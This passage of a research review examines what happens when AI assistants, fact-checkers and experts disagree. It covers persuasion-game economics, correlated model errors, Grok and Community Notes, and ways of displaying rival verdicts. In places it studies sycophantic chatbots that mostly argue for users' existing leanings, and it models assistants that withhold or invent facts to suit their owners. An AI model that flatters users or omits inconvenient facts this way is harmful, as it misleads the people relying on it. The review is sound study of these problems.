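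Attitudes affected the ratings more than knowledge did. Conservatives were more likely than liberals to blame interests and values for the dispute about sea level, and people who distrusted science were more likely to do so for the dispute about salt. *Public perceptions of expert disagreement* (Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues, 2015), an earlier survey by some of the same researchers, found that less educated people more often blamed incompetence, while more educated people more often blamed bias or the difficulty of the subject. In the 2019 studies, education made no significant difference.

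Scientific knowledge didn't have a consistent effect either. People who knew more science were more likely to blame complexity for the dispute about nanotechnology, but less likely to blame it for the dispute about salt. Perhaps they thought the question about salt had an answer.

Dieckmann and Johnson also describe research on Israeli students that distinguishes three attitudes to disagreement. Some people think one expert must be right. Others think knowledge is too subjective for anyone to say who is right. A third group accepts that knowledge is uncertain but thinks some claims are better supported than others. Someone with the second attitude might see two assistants disagree about a settled fact and conclude that nobody knows, which is the reaction critics of showing disagreement fear most.

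None of these surveys asked about assistants, which often disagree for more ordinary reasons, such as different search results, different dates or different readings of one word. People who treat method and competence as the same thing may conclude from these differences in method that one assistant is bad. Others may suspect bias. A German study that Dieckmann and Johnson cite found that people were more likely to blame a disagreement on the scientists' motives when one scientist worked in industry and the other at a university. A well-known owner such as Elon Musk could similarly affect how people explain an assistant's answers.

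### Rival fact-checkers

Fact-checkers do the job that users increasingly give to assistants, and their ratings can also conflict. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, compared 11,639 articles from Snopes with 10,710 from PolitiFact, two American fact-checking sites. They found a matching claim at PolitiFact for 749 of the claims that Snopes had checked. The sites gave the same rating to 521 of these and different ratings to 228, or 30%. Merging True with Mostly True, and False with Mostly False, still left 193 disagreements.

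The researchers then read the 228 cases and found only one real contradiction. In 98 cases the ratings differed because the sites used different rating systems, with Snopes having extra labels such as Satire and Scam. In another 57 the claims were similar but differed in an important detail. Most of the rest differed because the sites checked the claim at different times.

The other 59 cases involved a difference in focus. For example, Snopes gave a rating of False to a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise in 2022. PolitiFact rated nearly the same claim Mostly False. Both sites agreed that salaries hadn't changed since 2009, but PolitiFact gave the claim some credit because office budgets had increased. Anyone who read both articles would have learned the same facts from each.

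Rival fact-checkers give claims different labels nearly as often as rival models do. Snopes and PolitiFact differed on 30% of matching claims, and the average pair of models in the Lenz test differed on about 37%. But almost none of the fact-checkers' disagreements were about facts, while a rough reading of the Lenz data suggests that about one in five of the models' disagreements were.

The comparison makes fact-checkers seem to agree more than they do. They choose which claims to check, so they can avoid those they can't resolve, and each site can read the other's work. In Renault and colleagues' study, the fact-checkers all rated the same posts and agreed only 64% of the time.

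Earlier research also found more conflict on harder claims. Lee, Xiong and colleagues cite two such studies. In one, three fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the national debt. In the other, two fact-checkers agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods but agreed less often on statements in between. Both studies used small, hand-collected samples, which may partly explain why their results differ from the larger comparison.

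This evidence reveals little about how readers respond. Lee, Xiong and colleagues argue that consistent verdicts make fact-checkers more credible and mention a concern that conflicting ones leave people uncertain, but they did not test either idea. Readers also seldom face conflicting verdicts, because only about 6% of the claims one site checked had a match at the other. Assistants will try to assess almost any claim, so their users can run into contradictions far more often.

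### How assistants differ from human sources

Fox viewers knew the reputation of both channels, and someone comparing two scientists can look up where they work and what they have published. Users rarely have a comparable record of an assistant's past answers on the subject. The experiment on historical dates is the closest match in this respect, because the advisers were strangers with labels such as #37, new ones appeared for each question, and nobody learned the right answers. Participants relied heavily on their own judgment.

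*Advice from artificial intelligence* (Baines, Dalal and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on AI advisers, reports that people tend to hold past mistakes against AI more than against humans. This could make users quick to abandon an assistant that gets something wrong, but only if they find out about the error.

AI assistants also differ from human experts in tone. When two doctors disagree, one may hesitate or admit that the case is outside their field, which gives the patient a reason to prefer the other. Users don't get this clue when two assistants sound equally confident.

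Perceived neutrality could make people more or less willing to accept an assistant's answer. Many Fox viewers presumably expected CNN to oppose their views, and some of the Republicans on Twitter may have reacted against the politicians as much as the messages. A user who sees an assistant as impartial has less reason to dismiss an unwelcome answer as partisan. Baines and colleagues cite research in which people preferred AI advice for arithmetic and human advice for recognising emotions, so people may trust assistants more on questions that seem objective. Disputed political facts fall somewhere between arithmetic and emotions, and the partisan reactions to Grok suggest that not every assistant seems neutral.

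Neutrality also makes it harder to choose between two assistants that contradict each other. Someone who sees Fox and CNN disagree can at least ask which channel had a motive to leave something out. If both assistants seem impartial and equally sure, and neither gives its evidence, it is easiest to side with the one closer to what the user already thought.

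## Whether competing assistants make public belief more accurate

A single user benefits from a second assistant only by noticing a contradiction and handling it well. The public might benefit even if most people never compare answers, because competition can push companies to reveal facts they would rather leave out. But the public could also be worse off if people who use different assistants come to believe different things, or if the assistants are so alike that everyone picks up the same mistakes.

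### When rivals reveal everything

In 1986 the economists Milgrom and Roberts analysed a "persuasion game", in which interested parties can withhold facts but can't lie. As Gentzkow and Shapiro explain in *Competition and Truth in the Market for News* (2008), the audience in this game always learns the truth if it hears every party and, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants people to know it.

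Suppose six facts bear on whether a factory polluted a river. Four suggest that it did and two that it didn't, and each fact doubles the odds of the conclusion it supports. Assistant A's owner wants people to blame the factory, so A leaves out the two facts in its favour. Assistant B's owner wants people to clear the factory, so B leaves out the other four. This is where a user ends up after starting at 50% and taking every reported fact at face value:

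| What the user reads | Facts for and against | Belief that the factory did it |
|---|---|---|
| Both assistants | 4 and 2 | 80% |
| Only A | 4 and 0 | 94% |
| Only B | 0 and 2 | 20% |
| Both, but B invents two facts | 4 and 4 | 50% |
| Both, but B hides the same facts as A | 4 and 0 | 94% |

Each assistant leaves out facts its owner dislikes, but someone who reads both has all the evidence an impartial investigator would have. This is no longer true if assistants can make facts up, because B can then invent as many as it needs. It also isn't true if both owners dislike the same facts, because both assistants then omit them and the second answer only seems to confirm the first. Probably the most common failure is that people ask only one assistant. The town then splits between people who are 94% sure the factory did it and people who are 80% sure it didn't, although neither assistant said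 anything false. A user who knew each owner's interests would discount a one-sided answer, but couldn't tell how much was missing.

People who use only one source can still benefit from competition. In the 1870s, the Crédit Mobilier bribery scandal in the United States involved mainly Republican congressmen. Republican newspapers at first called the charges lies, and their readers were much less likely to learn the important facts. But many people read more than one paper, and the Republican papers eventually reported as many of the key facts as the Democratic ones. Gentzkow and Shapiro suggest that the editors feared losing credibility once some readers had learned the truth elsewhere.

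Competition would discipline AI companies in this way only if enough users noticed an assistant's omission and the company suffered for it. Anyone could compare two newspapers' front pages, but an assistant gives each user a private answer that may be different the next day, so its omissions are harder to expose.

Competition can also make it harder for a government to suppress a story. In a model by Besley and Prat that Gentzkow and Shapiro describe, the government has to pay every news company the value of an exclusive, because any company that refuses will have the story to itself. If an exclusive is worth $3 million to each company and silence is worth $10 million to the government, the government can afford to pay off three companies but not four. The model assumes that everyone learns the story once one company publishes it, which is much less likely when a chatbot tells the story to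 one person.

### When competition hides information

More competition doesn't always produce more information. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives an example in which two drug companies can each reveal how well their own drug works or keep quiet. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half the patients always buy the drug that looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work.

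Each company sells to 25% of patients if both keep quiet and to 34% if both reveal their results. If only one reveals its results, it sells to 20% and its rival to 40%. Each company therefore sells more by keeping quiet, whatever the other does, and patients learn nothing. Had the companies colluded, both would have revealed their results and sold more.

The problem disappears if each company can also publish results about its rival's drug. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove a general version of this. Competition is guaranteed not to leave people less informed than collusion would, whatever the competitors want, only if each competitor can provide on its own any extra information that all of them could provide together. Assistants roughly meet this condition for facts on the open web, which any of them can report, but not for facts that only one company holds, such as its internal tests of its own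 model.

The theory also assumes that people can absorb everything without effort, so nobody can hide an awkward fact among useless messages. Kartik, Lee and Suen show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (2019) that an extra source can leave people worse off when sources lose something by disclosing facts, because each source may disclose less when it expects the others to disclose more.

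Bias can also come from users. *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) models newspapers whose readers like to see their beliefs confirmed. When readers disagree, competing papers slant towards opposite extremes, but someone who reads them all can still get an unbiased picture. When readers share a bias, every paper slants the same way, and competition only makes the papers cheaper. By this logic, rival assistants that try to please their users would help least with misconceptions that nearly everyone holds.

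### Biases that cancel out

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) apply this kind of theory to AI. They ask when several assistants, each with the wrong aims, can serve a user as well as one with exactly the right aims. Their main condition is that some weighted average of the assistants' aims comes close to the user's.

They give the example of a doctor who consults assistants made by drug companies. Suppose there are two companies, and each wants patients to recover but also gains when the doctor prescribes its own drug and loses the same amount when the doctor prescribes its rival's. When the two companies' aims are averaged, the gains and losses from sales cancel, leaving only the patients' health, which is what the doctor cares about.

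Suppose the assistants' misleading advice lowers patients' health by 10 points. If either assistant began telling the doctor everything she needed, she would choose the right treatment, regardless of which one had changed. In the sum of the two companies' gains from that change, the sales cancel and the health counts twice, for a total of 20 points. At least one company must therefore gain 10 points or more, so it would rather be honest, and the misleading advice can't last. If the average of the companies' aims matches the doctor's only to within ε, her expected result is at most 2ε worse than it would be with a perfect assistant.

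The proof requires the doctor to know how each assistant behaves before she consults it and to combine their answers perfectly. Collina and colleagues also prove a version for someone who tests all the assistants and then uses only the best, which is closer to how people choose a product. But that person must measure which assistant serves them best, and people rarely get the feedback they would need to do that on contested facts.

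The condition also fails if the assistants share a bias. If every drug company's assistant prefers branded drugs to a cheap generic, no average of their aims will remove that preference. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) likewise describes the result as a guarantee that holds when the models are diverse enough. Collina and colleagues found that a blend of many simulated AI judges matched human film ratings and survey answers better than any single judge, but those tests covered tastes and opinions, not disputed facts.

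### Three models, similar errors

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured how similar rival models' errors are. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, which counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Spiro estimates that three such models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones.

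These correlations probably exaggerate how alike the models' mistakes are. Suppose two forecasters both give a 30% chance to events that happen three times in ten. Both have an error of −0.7 when an event happens and +0.3 when it doesn't, so their errors are perfectly correlated even though neither has made a mistake. Some of the correlation between the three models must also come from unpredictable outcomes. Spiro compares the models' correlation with figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but those figures come from other research. Correlating the models' errors with those of the Metaculus crowd on the same questions would have been more informative.

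There is better evidence that the models' errors tend to be in the same direction. All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The crowd was much more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.084 compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models, which means many of the models' errors were avoidable. However, the crowd could follow the news, while the models got only the question and some background. The models are also several generations old, and newer ones forecast much better.

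Spiro then looked for signs that people had picked up the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Between the start of that month and the following February, the crowd's forecasts tended to move towards the models' answers, but both the crowd and the models tended towards the truth. After Spiro allowed for this, the crowd had moved about 2% of the distance towards the models' answers, with a 95% interval from −3% to 7%. The study had a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small, so it can't rule one out.

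The timing is a more serious problem, because nobody could have consulted GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2023, before either existed. The test could detect an influence only if the original ChatGPT had similar biases and the crowd had picked them up within three months. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, so casual users may be easier to influence.

Finally, Spiro compared the biases of people and models across five topics. Before ChatGPT, the two had a correlation of 0.87, which Spiro takes as a sign that the models learned their biases from human writing. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28, but the difference could easily be chance. The 0.87 also depends heavily on technology, where people and models both overestimated by 25 points. Without that topic, the correlation is about 0.55. If Spiro is right, though, assistants are most likely to share the mistakes people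 already make, and asking several assistants would mostly confirm those mistakes.

### Flattery that brings people together

An assistant that flatters users by telling them all they're right could push people who start out on different sides further apart, even if they all use the same product. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this with 1,510 Americans in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). Each person faced ten decisions from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill, forecasting the stock market or sharing money with a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, then decided either on their own or after a chat of up to four minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

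The chatbots were sycophantic, in that 62% of the arguments they raised, on average, supported the way the person was already leaning. Even so, chatting brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together. Their choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart without a chat, and chatting narrowed that gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82.3% expected the gap to widen. The survey may have encouraged that answer, because the question came right after one about whether the chatbot would be sycophantic.

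But when the researchers told the chatbot to make people feel confident in their leanings, the share of its arguments that supported those leanings rose to 77% and the narrowing nearly disappeared. The ordinary chatbots seem to have brought people's choices closer together because they also gave useful information. On tasks with a right answer, they improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, and choices converged more in conversations where the chatbot stated more facts.

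A chatbot that confidently gave everyone the same wrong answer could also have narrowed the gap, so convergence doesn't show that beliefs became more accurate. The tasks were mostly personal or financial decisions, and none involved publicly disputed facts. Conlon and Schwardmann mention another study in which standard models had no effect on people's attitudes towards four polarised political issues.

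The experiment also gives some evidence against the fear that competing companies will win users by telling them what they want to hear. People rated the more flattering chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. The researchers also sent the opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, and found no trend towards more flattery since 2024. But all 102 models gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Competition doesn't remove this kind of shared bias, because someone who consults a second assistant will probably get another answer that leans their way.

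### Grok and crowd-written notes on X

Researchers can study real public disputes on X because Grok and Community Notes volunteers assess some of the same posts. For *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 requests to Grok and its replies from March to May 2025. In about 18% of the requests, users asked whether something was true.

Grok typically replied within three minutes of a request, whereas posts that eventually got a visible note from the volunteers waited a median of 21 hours for it. For 86% of those posts, someone had asked Grok before the note appeared. But the median Grok reply got 44 views and no likes, while a visible note appears under the post itself. Only 4.9% of the posts that people asked Grok about received any note, and raters found fewer than one in five of those notes helpful enough to display. Posts that prompted more requests to Grok were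 no more likely to get a visible note, so the two systems seem to work separately.

*Fact-check?* covers a later period, January and February 2026, and examines 29,294 posts whose truth users had questioned. Only 3.3% carried a visible Community Note, and there were about 30 Grok answers for each post that did. When Grok gave a plain verdict, it called 51% of the posts true. Volunteers had written 2,981 notes confirming questioned posts, but X displays only notes that call a post misleading, so Community Notes can't help people who wrongly doubt a true post.

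In the same study, a Perplexity model judged a sample of the posts. Where it reached a verdict, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Renault and colleagues found less agreement between the public bots, but they also included ratings less clear-cut than "true" or "false", which give two systems more ways to differ.

Neither study of the notes measured whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate, but the studies suggest why the Crédit Mobilier mechanism may be weak on X. Republican editors had to give in because many of their readers had seen the other side's story. When Grok gets something wrong, typically only a few dozen people see the answer, and the original post is unlikely to get a visible correction.

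### What a population gains and loses from variety

Suppose every assistant is right about 90% of claims and people believe all of their own assistant's answers. In the first country, everyone uses the same assistant. In the second and third, people divide equally among five. The five assistants' errors are independent in the second country and have a correlation of 0.56 in the third, as Hossain and colleagues found for three leading models.

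| | One assistant | Five, independent errors | Five, correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of people who are wrong | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Claims on which most people are wrong | 10% | 0.9% | 9% |
| Claims on which everybody is wrong | 10% | 0.001% | 3% |
| Claims on which people disagree | 0% | 41% | 16% |

(The last column uses the beta-binomial distribution, a standard way to model errors that cluster on certain claims.)

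Using different assistants doesn't make the average person more accurate, but it changes which people are wrong about which claims. If the assistants' errors are independent, the majority is almost always right, but people disagree about four claims in ten. If the errors are correlated to a realistic degree, people disagree much less, and the majority is wrong nearly as often as when everyone uses one assistant. Having five similar assistants would therefore make majority votes almost no more accurate.

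The public would gain more if it had a good way to find out which minority was right. With one assistant, nobody has the correct answer to 10% of claims, so nobody can point out the error. With five correlated assistants, that falls to about 3%. On the other 7%, at least a fifth of the population has the right answer and could correct the others if they listened. The value of variety therefore depends on journalists, fact-checkers and systems like Community Notes, which can turn a disagreement into a correction that everyone sees.

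How much harm is done when assistants disagree depends on how people choose among them. If people chose at random, most families and workplaces would include users of several assistants, and many contradictions would come up in conversation. But when people choose by party, as Grok's and Perplexity's users on X partly do, each side may hear its own errors repeated and rarely meet anyone with the correct answer. It's also hard for people to argue about what to do if they can't agree on what happened.

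The similarity between assistants may limit this harm. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, the philosopher Dan Williams argues that Grok gives much the same expert-aligned information as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, despite Elon Musk's attempts to steer it away from progressive views. If he is right, the similarity that worries Spiro also gives people on opposite sides a common set of facts, most of them probably true.

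People might be able to keep those shared facts without sharing every mistake, because similar assistants can still draw on varied evidence. Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that a single news company can consult many independent sources and summarise them, while a dozen competitors add little if they all reprint the same wire story. One Full Fact article likewise seems to have corrected several rival models. Losing the people who do that original checking could harm the accuracy of public belief more than losing one of five similar assistants.

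## Ways of presenting disagreement and what each does

A company that puts one question to several models has to decide what users see when the models disagree. For the Iran claim, it could show all five verdicts, report how many models gave each one, merge them into one answer, or explain why they differ. It could also show a second opinion only when the user clicks a button, have two models debate the claim, or give no verdict at all. A good format would lead people to give up wrong answers more often than right ones. Researchers have mostly tested these formats one at a time and on different tasks, so comparisons between them are rough.

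### Answers side by side

The simplest display would put Claude's "True" next to Grok's "False", with each model's reasons underneath. *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) tested something similar with 178 people, who tried to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones. Everyone judged the same 20 reviews with one model's verdicts to help them. One group also saw the words that supported each verdict. Another group saw those words plus a second model's opposite verdict and the words that supported it.

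People who saw the second model followed the first one's mistakes significantly less often, but their overall accuracy did not change significantly. If accuracy stayed the same, they rejected one more right verdict for every additional wrong one they rejected. That is slightly better than doubting verdicts at random, because the first model was right on 12 of the 20 reviews. The two models disagreed on all 20, so nobody could use disagreement to decide which reviews needed more care. A few participants said they followed whichever passage had more highlighting, which suggests that people might follow a longer answer over a better one.

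This experiment mainly found that over-reliance fell when people saw each model's reasons, although Mishra and colleagues cite it as finding that showing reasons could increase over-reliance. No group saw the second verdict without reasons, so we don't know how much the reasons contributed. The display also identified the dissenting model only as "another model". Naming Claude and Grok might change the effect, since Americans' reactions to fact-checks split by party when they knew Grok had written them.

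### A vote count

The verdicts on the Iran claim were two True, two Mostly False and one False, so no label had a majority. Reporting a three-to-two vote against the claim requires deciding that Mostly False counts as False.

People may read a split as a sign that nobody knows, even when the majority is reliable. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often this could happen. Suppose K advisers are each right with probability p and err independently, and let q = 1 − p. The chance that at least two advisers are on each side is

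1 − q^(K−1)(Kp + q) − p^(K−1)(Kq + p)

With five advisers who are each right 90% of the time, this happens on 8% of questions. With twenty, it happens on 61%, so the panel looks more divided even though its majority is more accurate, at over 99.999%.

The size of the majority matters too. If 14 advisers are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time on average, but only 84.5% of the time when they split eight to six. A user should trust that narrow majority less than usual, but far more than its 57% share of the vote suggests. People may not make that distinction, since Tsuchiya and Baba found that division within a panel can discourage people from following its majority without making them more accurate.

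These calculations assume that the models' errors are independent. Rival models share many of their mistakes, so a real panel will probably split less often, and be wrong more often when unanimous, than the formula implies. A label such as "all three relied on the same article" may not stop users from trusting this agreement too much. Mishra and colleagues cite research by Yousif, Aboody and Keil in which people treated agreement between dependent sources as independent confirmation, even after learning that only independent support should count.

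### One answer that notes dissent

A synthesis of the Iran verdicts could give the dates of both votes, then add that two models called the claim true and three put it on the false side. This keeps most of the convenience of a single answer.

In Perplexity's Model Council, one model merges the answers of three others. *Perplexity launches Model Council to cross validate AI answers across top models* gives Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 as examples of the three. At launch, Model Council was available only to Max subscribers on the web. Mozilla.ai's *The Star Chamber* keeps more of the structure of the disagreement, sorting comments on a piece of code by whether the models agree, disagree or raise a point that the others missed. Copilot's Model Council and LLMartini are other variations on the idea.

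The weak point is the model that merges the answers. If it drops a correct minority answer, the user may never know there was one. It may also be no better than the user at deciding which answer is right. In a study of AI debates about COVID-19, GPT-4o picked the correct side 69.8% of the time as judge, while people did so 70.1% of the time. Judging a debate differs from summarising three answers, but both require a model to choose between conflicting claims.

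Two experiments on other tasks suggest that a synthesis would be a weak warning. In the used-car experiment, people who saw an overall verdict ignored the underlying conflict. In the hotel-review experiment, people who saw a single model list the evidence on both sides followed wrong verdicts more often than people who saw a second model dissent.

### Saying why the answers differ

For the Iran split, the explanation might be that some models had counted the procedural vote in May as approval and others had not. Users could then check the one fact that mattered. For the claim about slavery, the explanation would give the two meanings of "illegal".

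Mishra and colleagues found that separate explanations for each verdict did not help people use conflicting verdicts. They recommend showing the partial verdicts only when these conflict, explaining the conflict, and stating what it means for the system's reliability, but they haven't tested these changes. They point out that earlier designs that helped people tell right advice from wrong gave them information about how likely the advice was to be correct. A panel could do the same by reporting how often each model had been right on past claims the models disagreed on.

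Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight inconsistencies, along with stating uncertainty and encouraging users to check sources. They note that this won't help when answers are consistently wrong. A model may also invent a plausible reason for the difference. Differences in date, source or wording are the safest to report, because users can check them.

If a second opinion appeared only on request, most people would see one answer. Someone who asked Grok about the Iran claim would see only "False" unless they clicked for another view. Such a button did well in the film-review experiment, but that result comes from 31 people who chose to click.

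### Two AIs arguing opposite sides

In a debate, one AI would argue that the Senate had approved the resolution and another that it had not, and the user would decide. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. The researchers selected 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates.

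Participants judged a claim true or false and rated their confidence. In half of the 896 sessions, they then followed a debate in which GPT-4o argued both sides for three rounds, cited sources and answered their questions. In the other half, they talked to a single GPT-4o adviser that argued for a side chosen at random, so it was wrong about half the time. All participants then judged the claim again. A session took about 11 minutes. The last two columns of this table were calculated from the published figures.

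| Views and format | Right before | Right after | Share of wrong answers corrected | Share of right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 43% | 13% |
| Mainstream, single adviser | 63.4% | 55.9% | 42% | 36% |
| Sceptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 46% | 17% |
| Sceptical, single adviser | 59.3% | 64.3% | 49% | 25% |

Both groups gained about seven percentage points from debate. The paper's summary gives 15.2 points for mainstream participants and 4.7 for sceptics, but those figures compare accuracy after a debate with accuracy after a single adviser. The difference for sceptics could be due to chance.

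Debate helped people keep more of their right answers than a single adviser did, but it corrected no more of their mistakes. When a single adviser argued against a correct answer, it talked people out of it about half the time. After a debate, people gave up only 15% of their right answers and 45% of their wrong ones. In most of the other experiments, disagreement made people doubt right and wrong advice alike, so this result is the strongest sign that a well-designed conflict can help.

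But an adviser that is wrong half the time is a weak comparison for debate. People ended up right 84% of the time when the single adviser argued for the truth and 37% when it argued against it. If they reacted the same way to a better adviser, one that was right more than about 70% of the time would match or beat the debate. One that was right 90% of the time would leave people right about 79% of the time, compared with 70% after a debate. Staging a debate on every question would therefore leave people right less often than a good assistant's advice alone would.

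The comparison is fairer for claims on which two equally accurate assistants disagree, because each is then right only about half the time, like the adviser in the experiment. A company could therefore give one answer when its models agree and offer a debate when they don't, although this would still miss errors that all the models share.

The experiment is a limited test of strong prior beliefs. Sceptics and mainstream participants started out almost equally accurate, so many of the claims may not have been about the issues that divided them. Confidence did seem to make people less likely to correct themselves. People who were wrong but less than 40% confident corrected themselves in 62% of debates, while those who were at least 70% confident did so in 33%.

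Both debaters were also the same model, with the same knowledge and blind spots. Rival assistants might bring different evidence, or one might argue better than the other. Few people checking a rumour on their phone will spend 11 minutes on it.

### Mainstream and fringe views together

Some designers want a chatbot to present several viewpoints so that people who distrust the mainstream will use it. Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026) built one called Infobot for *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*. It offered eight headlines about climate change, four mainstream and four "alternative", and summarised the articles that users picked. Two of the alternative articles described a secret plot, and the other two objected to climate alarmism. Participants each read at least four summaries and then rated the chatbot.

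The researchers expected conspiracy believers to trust it less, but found the reverse. In the first study, 84 Americans with strong conspiracy beliefs rated their trust at 5.48 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.39 for 93 people with weak ones. The believers were also more eager to use it again. However, the two groups hardly differed on whether humans cause global warming, so the mainstream articles may not have challenged the believers much. A second study therefore recruited people according to their beliefs about climate conspiracies. The 23 believers rated their trust at 5.54 on average, compared with 4.54 for the 35 non-believers.

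In the first study, participants who trusted the chatbot picked about the same mix of articles as those who didn't, but spent less time on three of the four mainstream ones. On one of these they averaged 13 seconds, compared with 30 for those who didn't trust it. They also spent less time on one of the alternative articles, so they may partly have been faster or less interested readers.

Every participant used the same balanced chatbot, so the studies can't show that balance caused the trust. A chatbot with only mainstream articles might have earned as much trust. The studies also didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate.

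Believers may have liked Infobot because it treated their views as equal to the scientific consensus, which is a clear case of false balance. Dolan (2026), in *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints*, quotes Dubey's own warning that the approach "risks creating a false equivalence". A display of rival assistants would be safer if it reflected the models' conclusions instead of reserving half the space for each side, but it might then lose some of the users that Infobot attracted.

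### An assistant that abstains

An assistant asked about the Iran claim in May could have replied that it had found a procedural vote but could not confirm final approval. This kind of reply may be the only accurate one when a question is unsettled. Its effect on users depends partly on whether they still listen when the assistant gives a definite answer.

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. The researchers told some participants that the AI would advise only when it judged its input useful, and this group saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. Everyone else got advice every time. All the advice was sound, and nobody learned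 whether their choices were right.

On the last two decisions, everyone got advice again. This is how often people switched to the AI's recommendation:

| Self-rated financial skill | AI always advised | AI had sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

The fall in the bottom row could be chance. Constant advice seems to have made people who considered themselves skilled less willing to listen over time, and abstention prevented that decline. They also found the task less mentally tiring when the AI sometimes abstained. The researchers think the lower fatigue explains the result, but they estimate that it accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points. People's actual accuracy on the decisions did not predict how they responded to abstention.

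The AI abstained at random, so users could learn nothing about the question from its abstentions. An assistant that abstained only when evidence was weak would give users a warning. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research in which first-person statements of uncertainty reduced over-reliance when people looked up information, and other research in which refusals frustrated users.

If Claude declines to judge a rumour and Grok calls it true, the only verdict the user gets comes from the less cautious system. Models would also have to abstain at the right times, but the three that diagnosed pupils' maths errors chose "not applicable" only about half as often as the experts did.

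### How the formats compare

Only the debate and the multi-viewpoint chatbot have been tested with people on publicly disputed subjects. An asterisk marks evidence that comes only from other tasks.

| Format | Likely benefit | Known failure or risk | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers side by side | People follow fewer wrong answers | They may also reject right ones | Moderate: hotel reviews, film reviews and a question about Nobel prizes* |
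| Vote count | Quick, and large majorities can improve accuracy | Close splits put people off, and shared errors look like confirmation | Moderate: predictions about strangers* |
| One synthesis that notes dissent | Little effort, with the facts in one place | People may ignore the dissent, or the merging model may drop the right answer | Weak: used cars and hotel reviews* |
| Explanation of why models differ | Points to the fact or word that needs checking | The explanation may be wrong | Very weak: a proposal based on the used-car results* |
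| Second opinion on request | Spares people who don't want one | People are poor at knowing when to ask | Weak: 31 people judging film reviews* |
| Two AIs arguing | People correct mistakes and keep most right answers | Slow, and probably worse than one accurate assistant | Moderate: one experiment on COVID-19 claims, with 68 people and one model |
| Mainstream and fringe views together | Conspiracy believers trust and want to use it | Makes fringe claims look as well supported as the consensus | Weak: two studies of trust, with no measure of accuracy |
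| Abstention | Avoids false certainty and may keep confident users listening | Users may turn to a less careful assistant | Moderate for later advice-taking: one experiment on personal finance* |
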